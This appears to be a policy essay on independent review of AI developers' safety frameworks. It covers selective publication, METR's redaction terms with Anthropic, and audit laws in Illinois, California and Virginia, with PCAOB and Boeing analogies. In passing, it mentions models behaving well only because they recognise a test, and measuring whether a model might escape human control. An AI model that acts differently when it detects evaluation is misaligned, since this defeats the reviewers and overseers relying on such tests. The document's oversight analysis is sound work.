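Suppose a reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's framework is sound. A reviewer approves 90% of sound frameworks and 30% of unsound ones. If the company announces a single review and the reviewer approves, the chance that the framework is sound rises to about 92%:

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.72 / 0.78 ≈ 0.92

Now suppose the company quietly commissions three separate reviews and publishes only an approval. A sound framework will get at least one approval 99.9% of the time, but an unsound one will get at least one 65.7% of the time, because the company can publish an approval unless all three reviewers reject the framework. A reader who knows about this policy should be only about 86% confident that the framework is sound after seeing an approval. If the company commissions ten reviews, that confidence should fall to 80.5%, so the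 approval is almost no evidence that the framework is sound.

A reader who doesn't know about the other reviews will keep believing the 92% figure, which could be badly wrong in a particular case. If only one of the three reviewers approved, a reader who saw all three verdicts would be only about 20% confident.

Readers can also learn from a company's silence. If they know that a review took place and the company withholds it, their confidence that the framework is sound should fall to about 36%, because reviewers reject 70% of unsound frameworks but only 10% of sound ones. If they think there was an even chance that a review took place, their confidence should fall only to about 72%. A company that keeps the existence of a review secret therefore avoids most of the loss of confidence that a bad result would cause.

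| What the reader knows | Confidence that the framework is sound |
|---|---|
| No information about reviews | 80% |
| One announced review, approval published | 92% |
| Three quiet reviews, only an approval published | 86% |
| One known review, withheld | 36% |
| Possibly one review, nothing published | 72% |

These figures assume that reviewers make their mistakes independently, that the company publishes an approval whenever it has one and withholds every rejection, and that readers know how accurate the reviewers are. If reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, extra reviews give the company fewer chances of a mistaken approval, so the 86% rises back toward 92%. A company might also withhold an approval for an innocent reason, such as a secret it can't separate from the findings. If it withheld one approval in five for such reasons, a withheld review would lower confidence to about 60%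 rather than 36%.

Companies should therefore announce reviews before they begin, naming the reviewer, the question and the expected publication date. This benefits a company with a sound framework, because a favorable review will then be more convincing. Announcements also help when the company can veto publication. Anthropic must approve what SecureBio publishes about biological weapons, but because it has publicly named SecureBio as an evaluator, a long silence would at least make people ask why. A list that reviewers update only when they publish is less useful. METR's website gives the date of every review METR has released, but it would not list one that a company had stopped.

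### The missing antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured what happens when drug companies choose which results to publish. They examined 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They could find the unpublished trials because companies had to register their trials with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and submit the results when they sought approval for a drug.

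The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared in a journal, 11 appeared in a form that made the result look positive, and only three appeared as the FDA had judged them. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have found positive results in 48 of 51, or 94%, while the FDA considered only 51% of all the trials positive.

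The drugs also seemed more effective than they were. The average effect, on a standard scale of the difference between drug and placebo, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. Each drug still did better than a placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials, so leaving out results had exaggerated a real benefit. An AI company that published only favorable reviews could mislead people in the same way, even if its safeguards did some good.

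The 11 misleading papers suggest that it is not enough to announce that a review exists. Several emphasized a favorable result that the researchers had not originally chosen as the main one. Trial registration addresses both problems by requiring researchers to publicly record a trial and its main measure before the trial starts. From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish new trials that had not been registered in advance, and a 2007 US law also required the results of many trials to be posted.

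Registration seems to have helped, but only partly. In 2022, Turner and colleagues examined 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Half were not positive, and of those 15, journals had reported seven accurately and omitted or misreported eight. For the older drugs, they had reported about one in ten accurately. The exaggeration of the drugs' effect had also fallen, from 0.10 to 0.05. Other changes in medicine may have contributed to these improvements.

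AI has no public register of this kind and no equivalent of the FDA's complete files. A basic register would be cheap because few organizations carry out these reviews. Each entry could list the company, the reviewer, the main question and the planned publication date, and it would remain even if the company cancelled the review.

### From approval to narrow redactions

METR's contracts have become much less restrictive since its first work with AI companies. It did its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude under confidentiality agreements, which is one reason *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says nobody should regard those tests as audits.

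In early 2026, companies still had something close to a veto over what was published. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote a private report for each of the four participants, who could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in public, according to the announcement in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Participants could also withdraw without an announcement, so a company could have kept an embarrassing result private.

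Anthropic did not stop METR (2026) from publishing a review on May 8 that called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public material that METR considered, including Anthropic's internal review and five passages missing from the public version of an earlier report. Readers at least knew that METR had seen material they could not.

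For the assessment that METR began in August, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended significantly on it.

The terms changed again in October, when METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gave up its right to block publication and can ask for redactions only in narrow categories. The categories listed in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, such as customer data, are the same ones METR's access excludes. METR can also describe what kind of information Anthropic removed and say publicly whether it thinks the redaction was justified. This last right is valuable because a company that applies a category too broadly risks a public objection.

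METR published its August assessment on November 5, three weeks after Anthropic announced the new terms, but the broader redaction right still applied to it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the assessment as separate from the embedded team's work. Its heavy redactions are therefore not evidence that the October terms have failed. The better test will come when the embedded team wants to publish something that Anthropic would prefer to keep private and that doesn't clearly fit one of the categories.

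### The redactions of November 2026

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions even covered the detailed description of the data, and Mowshowitz quotes the summary that replaced it.

To show readers where the gaps were, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted other significant redactions in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

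The missing evidence matters because the public evidence leaves so much room for doubt. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR's estimate from test scores ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on assumptions about task difficulty. METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Its overall judgment that the pace of progress had roughly doubled therefore rested partly on material that readers can't see.

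METR's team did not fully agree on that judgment, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Other experts might well interpret it differently, but they cannot see it. METR acknowledged, in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat, that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal."

The assessment still made public something that Anthropic had not disclosed. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in its August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that an overall factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative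 than "less than two."

That difference matters because a doubling is one of the conditions for Anthropic's threshold on automated research. Anthropic could have redacted the comparison and didn't, which is to its credit. But its decision suggests that revealing the private wording was not especially dangerous, so Anthropic could probably have been as frank about its uncertainty in August.

### What secrecy protects

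Anthropic said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. McCandlish admitted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would give rivals a "roadmap." He added that faster rivals would increase the risks that worried METR.

Anthropic has also said that some safety information could help malicious people. This risk is the strongest reason for secrecy when a review covers weapons or ways to bypass a filter. A published list of prompts that defeat a bioweapon filter could do serious harm, and most readers would learn little from it. They mainly need to know how many prompts the reviewer tried, how many worked and whether the company fixed the problem. A reviewer can usually publish that information safely.

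Commercial secrets are a weaker reason, because revealing them would mainly harm the company, while the public bears much of the risk if a review is wrong. But no company will open its records to a reviewer who might publish the details of its training methods. A time limit would be a reasonable compromise. For example, Anthropic could agree to release commercially sensitive passages after 18 months, when many of the details would be out of date. METR would then write its review knowing that outsiders could later check whether it had interpreted the evidence fairly.

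The argument that publishing would speed up rivals is harder to assess. If a company has found a much faster way to improve its models, publishing the method could make the whole industry more dangerous. But the argument is strongest when progress is fastest, so the public would get the least evidence just when it had good reason to worry. Companies could also easily overuse the argument, since almost any detail about research might help a competitor a little.

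The risk of helping rivals is a stronger reason to hide how a company achieved its gains than to hide how large they are. The size of a speedup may show rivals, for example, that a line of research is worth pursuing, but they would learn much more from the method. A company that wants to redact a measurement of its progress should therefore have to explain why the number itself would be useful to others.

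Keeping evidence secret also slows research on measuring risk. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. An accountant can report that a company's books follow the rules without printing every invoice, since other accountants know the rules and how to check them. AI reviewers are still working out the rules, and other researchers can't improve methods or correct mistakes they never see. If METR is the only outside group with the evidence, a mistake in its reasoning could go uncorrected for the same reasons as a mistake inside Anthropic.

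More people could examine the evidence without making it public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress ask for the full report and subpoena it if necessary. Less confrontationally, a second group of reviewers could read the report at Anthropic's offices and publish a short statement on whether they agree with METR. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak or theft. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A few people reading on company computers would add much less risk than sending copies to several organizations.

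### Standard terms for disclosure

If reviewers agree on minimum terms, a company has less room to negotiate the terms of each review. METR published its own approach in October 2026, the day before Anthropic announced the embedded team. It includes the same rights to disclose redactions that METR used in November. METR's review of the automated-research section of Anthropic's August report opens by stating those rights, so readers learn the terms before the conclusions.

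One reviewer's policy has limited effect, because a company that dislikes it can hire another reviewer. A standard shared by many reviewers would make this harder. The AI Evaluator Forum has proposed one, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes the standard as part of METR's work. If most competent reviewers refused to work under worse conditions, a company that insisted on a secret veto would have few to choose from. But a small organization may accept poor terms rather than lose access to an important model. Illinois has avoided this problem by requiring publication by law.

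In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard format for a short statement to be published with an evaluation. An audit card covers six subjects: who the auditors are, what they examined, their methods, their access, the integrity of the process and how others can review the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports they studied left out important context, such as conflicts of interest or the kind of access the auditors had.

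The integrity section of the card could state whether the company had a veto, what it could redact and whether it redacted anything. If this information were in the same place on every card, readers could quickly see that METR published one review under broad redaction rights and another under narrow ones. But a card accompanies a published report, so readers wouldn't see the card for a review that the company suppressed. The reviewer could solve this by publishing a partial card at the start of the review, with the question, the contract terms and the deadline.

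## Who checks the reviewers, and what follows a bad finding

Even when readers know the terms of a review, careless reviewers can keep finding work and companies can ignore sound findings. A working system also needs someone who can disqualify poor reviewers and someone who must act on bad findings. Most government and company rules so far leave at least one of these roles unfilled.

### The Illinois audit requirement

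In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of large AI developers. The similar laws in California and New York have no such requirement (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires certain developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the part of the Act on safety frameworks. The requirement covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. It applies to each developer from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

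Under the independence test, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor, pays it directly and decides whether to hire it again. The Act does not define "financial interest." If the term covers only shares and loans, a consulting firm could audit a developer while earning far more from installing that developer's models for clients.

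Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can make them read the materials on its premises and restrict what they copy or write down. The Act does not mention interviews. Neither its whistleblower rules nor California's list outside reviewers among the people to whom safety staff can report a danger.

The audit is mainly a compliance review. A framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds and safeguards, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company whose thresholds are far too high can pass. The audit also includes a limited review of the company's claims, because the same part of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an auditor checking compliance would have to consider whether the company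 had made any. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which would probably excuse many overconfident risk reports.

The company must publish the audit report, with a summary, within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, and the Act does not entitle them to the full report.

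Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Every covered company has at least $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, so the largest fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. The embarrassment of a published breach may be a stronger deterrent.

The Act provides no penalty for a careless auditor and gives nobody the power to disqualify one. The attorney general might be able to argue that a company that hired an incompetent auditor had failed to get the audit the law requires. But any penalty would fall on the company, and the auditor could keep working for others.

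### Vetting reviewers in California and Virginia

California plans to vet reviewers but does not require anyone to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on September 9, 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an AI auditor can gain or lose designation as an "independent verification organization". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency's procedures for suspending or ending a designation must account for conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports, poor documentation, weak cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on a reviewer's competence.

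These procedures could give California real power to disqualify reviewers, but the agency also needs a way to discover bad work. The law does not require it to re-examine any reviews. Designated organizations must send an annual report on their methods, governance and funding, but this is their own account. The agency might learn of a careless review only through a complaint or after an accident.

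The law also requires the agency to consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the systems, but their employers will have a say in the criteria for their own reviewers.

Under an early version of the bill, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and courts would have presumed that a developer with a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). This would have given companies a strong reason to get certified, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the result as a voluntary framework.

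A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that the governor signed it on the same day. The Transparency Coalition, whose experts testified at hearings on both bills, writes in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that unregistered people and companies may not offer or conduct AI audits. The ban's reach depends on what counts as an audit. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analyzed in July 2025 required registration only for audits required by a state law. California does not require audits of the largest AI developers, so under that definition METR could have kept reviewing Anthropic without registering.

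According to another 2025 analysis, from the California Legislature, the bill would have banned auditors from knowingly making material misrepresentations and required them to keep supporting documents for at least ten years. The record-keeping rule is useful for checking reviewers, because an inspector can't re-examine a review if the evidence is gone.

Virginia has done less. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license AI auditors and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

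### The European code and the White House accord

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A company can skip the outside tests only if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search.

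These tests provide evidence for a claims review. The code also calls for adequacy and compliance reviews. Companies must regularly assess whether their framework is good enough and whether they are following it, but they can do this themselves. No official body accredits the evaluators. The code is stronger on consequences, because the AI Act lets the Commission demand changes to a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also appoint its own experts to evaluate the model.

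The White House accord has no comparable powers behind it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which later reports list under its parent, SpaceX) signed it on September 29, 2026. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four layers of checking. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

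The outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended." This is a compliance review, and it does not assess whether the intended controls are sufficient. The accord also does not address auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, or the publication of their reports, as the National Law Review points out. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing," according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

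On December 3, the companies agreed on a timeline with the White House. By December 31, 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

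The companies must hire auditors at least a month before the standards are due, so they may agree on the scope and price of an audit without knowing what the auditor will check. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Outside review it requires | Who can disqualify a reviewer | What follows a bad finding |
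|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act | Law; audits start in 2028 | Compliance, with a limited check of claims | Nobody | Publication with redactions; the attorney general may sue |
| California SB 813 | Law; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | None | The Government Operations Agency, by ending a designation | Nothing specified |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law ordering a study | None | Nobody yet | Nothing specified |
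| EU code | Voluntary, but linked to a binding law | Model tests that help to check claims | Nobody | The Commission can demand changes, restrict sales or impose fines |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Compliance | Nobody | A board committee should make sure the company fixes the problem |

Illinois will require audits but will not vet the auditors. California plans to vet auditors, although it will not require developers to be audited. A developer subject to the Illinois law could therefore choose to hire only organizations that California has designated. But California's criteria are due the day the Illinois requirement begins, so the first auditors may have to start without them.

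### Inspecting the auditors

American accounting firms used to check each other. Deloitte carried out the last peer review of Arthur Andersen, completed within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy, and gave the firm a clean report. Congress then gave the job to the PCAOB, an audit regulator that it created after the scandal and that the accounting firms do not control.

The PCAOB annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, often the riskier ones, and check the working papers to see whether the auditors had enough evidence for their opinion. The PCAOB can fine a firm or ban it from auditing public companies. It publishes the faults inspectors find in individual audits, but keeps criticisms of a firm's general quality controls private for 12 months and publishes them only if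 the firm has not dealt with them by then.

In 2023, the inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence in 46% of the audits inspected. The figure fell to 39% in 2024. Typical audits are probably better, because the inspectors look for difficult ones. An audit with too little evidence can also still reach the right conclusion. But investors who saw only the auditors' opinions could not have known which ones lacked support.

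Researchers have found several signs that inspections improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom the PCAOB could not inspect because their governments did not allow it. The auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began. Other differences between them may have changed over the same period, but this is much better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

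Weak auditors also left the market. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies after the new rules came in, and that these firms tended to be worse than those that stayed. Investors seem to have noticed the improvement. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, 2020) found that share prices responded more strongly to companies' profit announcements after the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors.

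Inspectors need supervision too. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG staff then improved the paperwork for some of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI inspector would need to keep secret which work it plans to examine and restrict its staff from taking jobs at the organizations it inspects.

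A modest inspection program could change a reviewer's incentives. The reviewer in the earlier example had a financial reason to report a problem only if the chance of exposure was above 20%. If an inspector re-examines one in three reviews and recognizes a false pass 75% of the time, inspections alone create a 25% chance of exposure. The Illinois law will probably cover no more than a dozen or so AI companies at first, so a small team could re-examine every audit rather than one in three.

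### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. The employees know the aircraft, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to replace them. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role. Boeing chose, paid and managed them, and only a few dozen FAA staff oversaw their work.

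The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing was under pressure to compete with Airbus and to avoid expensive pilot training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff discussed describing MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to closer scrutiny and more training.

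In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed pilots would respond in about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

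The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, and the FAA engineers responsible for certification were not fully aware of the change. A compliance review that checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure would not have uncovered the danger.

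In 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve each Boeing employee who acts on its behalf and allows penalties for Boeing managers who interfere with these employees. But in 2024, an expert panel set up under that law found that Boeing could still retaliate against them, for example through their pay.

The internal teams required by the White House accord will be in a similar position. They will know more than any outsider, but they will report to managers at the company whose controls they check. They would be more useful if the outside auditor could speak to them privately and the board committee, rather than management, decided their pay and promotion.

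### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has tried mandatory audits of AI for a much simpler purpose. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results.

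In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from only 18, or fewer than 5%. Outsiders can't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them and don't have to tell anyone if they conclude that it doesn't. The law covers only tools that "substantially" assist or replace human judgment, which the city defined narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than anything else, or lets it overrule people.

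The city did little to find out. It relied mostly on complaints, but applicants rarely know what software an employer has used. In a 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller looked at 32 companies that the city had already reviewed. City officials had found one problem among them, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations.

The law also doesn't require an employer to fix or stop using a tool, however much bias the audit finds. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from different groups, and the employer publishes the figures. The employer could still be sued under ordinary discrimination law.

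Illinois avoids the worst of these problems by defining large developers by computing power and revenue, which are much harder to dispute than the importance of a score. It also requires them to file a disclosure statement every year from 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed, which anyone can compare with the published audits. But a company decides what its own framework promises, and neither law requires it to make the changes an auditor recommends.

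### Whether qualified auditors exist

The most common objection to the Illinois law is that nobody can carry out the audits. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that AI safety has no recognized auditing standards, certified auditors or established methods. It said companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards" or face fines. NetChoice wanted legislators to remove the requirement, or at least delay it until a study had shown that such audits were possible.

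NetChoice is right about the lack of standards. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards," but none exist for the safety of advanced AI. A company could hire a competent auditor in good faith and later have to argue with the attorney general about whether the audit counted. Some of the testimony's other complaints no longer apply, because the phrase "unreasonable catastrophic risk," which NetChoice called impossible to interpret, is not in the Act that legislators passed.

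Supporters can reply that demand creates auditors and standards, as it did in accounting. In 1933, Congress required companies to have independent accountants certify their accounts before selling shares to the public, but American accountants did not adopt generally accepted auditing standards until the late 1940s. If Congress had waited for the standards, accountants would have had much less reason to write them.

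The same history shows what can go wrong in the meantime. In 1938, investigators found that roughly a fifth of the assets reported by the drug company McKesson & Robbins did not exist. Its auditors had accepted records of warehouse goods without inspecting the goods themselves, which was normal practice. The profession started telling auditors to check inventories in person only after this scandal, and the equivalent in AI could be a disaster that kills people.

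METR has already reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times, and a compliance review is easier than the claims reviews it has carried out. An auditor can use existing methods to check whether a company ran the tests it promised or whether its filters were on. NetChoice's objection would be much stronger against a law that required auditors to certify a model as safe.

Demand may still be too small to support many auditors. If ten companies each paid $1 million a year, the market would be worth $10 million a year, enough for a few specialist teams. Companies could help by paying for trial audits before 2028, which Levi and colleagues suggest as a way to find problems early. Illinois could also publish a provisional standard and accept any audit that follows it, which would address NetChoice's reasonable complaint about uncertainty.

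### The dispute over accreditation

Once there are enough reviewers to choose from, somebody has to decide which are good enough. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' security and AI controls. She argues in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that the White House accord has a serious gap because it does not specify who is qualified to do the assessments. Two companies could keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business relationships, independent checks on the quality of reviews and, where appropriate, accreditation.

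Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so it would gain customers if accreditation became normal. That is a reason to check the details of her proposal, but most of it is sensible. She also doesn't simply favor firms like her own. She says assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, technical evaluators understand how models behave, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything.

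The main risk of accreditation is rewarding the wrong skills. An accrediting body can easily check whether a reviewer has a written conflict-of-interest policy and keeps good records, but it is much harder to check whether the reviewer would notice that a model was behaving well only because it recognized a test. A large firm with experienced compliance staff might therefore qualify more easily than a small group of specialists. Official recognition can also give false comfort, as it did when a certifier inspected the French implant factory for years without discovering that it was using the wrong silicone.

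Accreditors could reduce this problem by testing what reviewers can do. They could give each applicant a risk report with ten hidden flaws, along with the evidence behind it, and count how many flaws the applicant finds. They would need new cases every year, since applicants would share the old ones. The results would also show which reviewers tend to miss the same flaws, so that companies could avoid hiring two of them together.

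It is also unclear who should accredit the reviewers. Private bodies can act quickly, and Desai cites a new joint service from the American accountants' institute and the AI Underwriting Company that includes retesting AI agents every quarter. But a private accreditor may depend on fees from the reviewers it approves. California's agency will have less of this problem, though it will need staff who understand the most advanced models. Ziosi and colleagues conclude in the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's AI law that the state will have to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Accreditation by the state and inspection by a separate body would most closely match the system that improved financial audits.

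### What a bad finding triggers

So far, a bad finding in AI has usually led to a more accurate report. Anthropic added qualifications to its August risk report after Claude criticized the draft, and it raised its rating of the February risk after discovering the missing filters. Corrections like these do not by themselves reduce the risk.

The White House accord sends findings to a committee of independent directors, who can order managers to make changes. But it does not specify what the committee must do about a serious problem, or how quickly. Directors also have to consider the cost of delaying a product, and if the auditor's report stays private, nobody outside the company will know whether they ignored it.

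At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an external review of a risk report, but it had not done so when The Next Web reported on the missing bioweapon filters. It may have seen no need, because Anthropic had already invited METR and SecureBio. However, a review requested by the Trust would be most valuable when executives would rather not have one, and the discovery of the missing filters was an obvious occasion to request it. Even if the Trust does request a review, the policy does not require anyone to change a decision because of the findings.

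Government officials have more formal power. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, and Illinois will be able to as well. But neither state's law sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a reviewer who found that a company's thresholds were dangerously high would have no violation to report to the attorney general. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House task force on AI, has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while the government checked compliance and took enforcement action, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. For now, the accord does not assign compliance checks or enforcement to any agency.

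No outside reviewer can make an American company pause, and Anthropic has dropped its own early commitment to pause. METR found that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold for automated research, but this did not settle the matter, because Anthropic's policy gives the company the final judgment.

A regulator can also have a bad finding and fail to act on it. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if its MCAS software wasn't fixed. The FAA had told pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the analysis. The agency had the evidence and the authority to ground the fleet, but no rule required it to do so when the estimated risk was that high.

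Aviation also has a way to stop officials from quietly ignoring a finding. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. When it makes a recommendation to the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, the law gives the department 90 days to answer in writing and explain any refusal. The board publishes its recommendations and tracks the responses. It reports that recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations.

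AI companies could adopt a similar rule using the grades that METR already gives to its objections. A company would have to respond publicly to an issue graded significant within 90 days. An issue graded critical would delay the release of a model, or restrict its use inside the company, until the board committee had voted on the issue and published its reasons. The company could still disagree with the reviewer, but it would have to do so publicly.

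The drawback of automatic consequences is that a company facing a delay will press the reviewer to downgrade a critical issue to "significant", or will stop inviting reviewers. Such consequences would therefore work best where the law requires a review and the company cannot easily replace the reviewer. Even a voluntary version would improve on the accord, and the board committees that are supposed to meet by January 31, 2027 could adopt one then.
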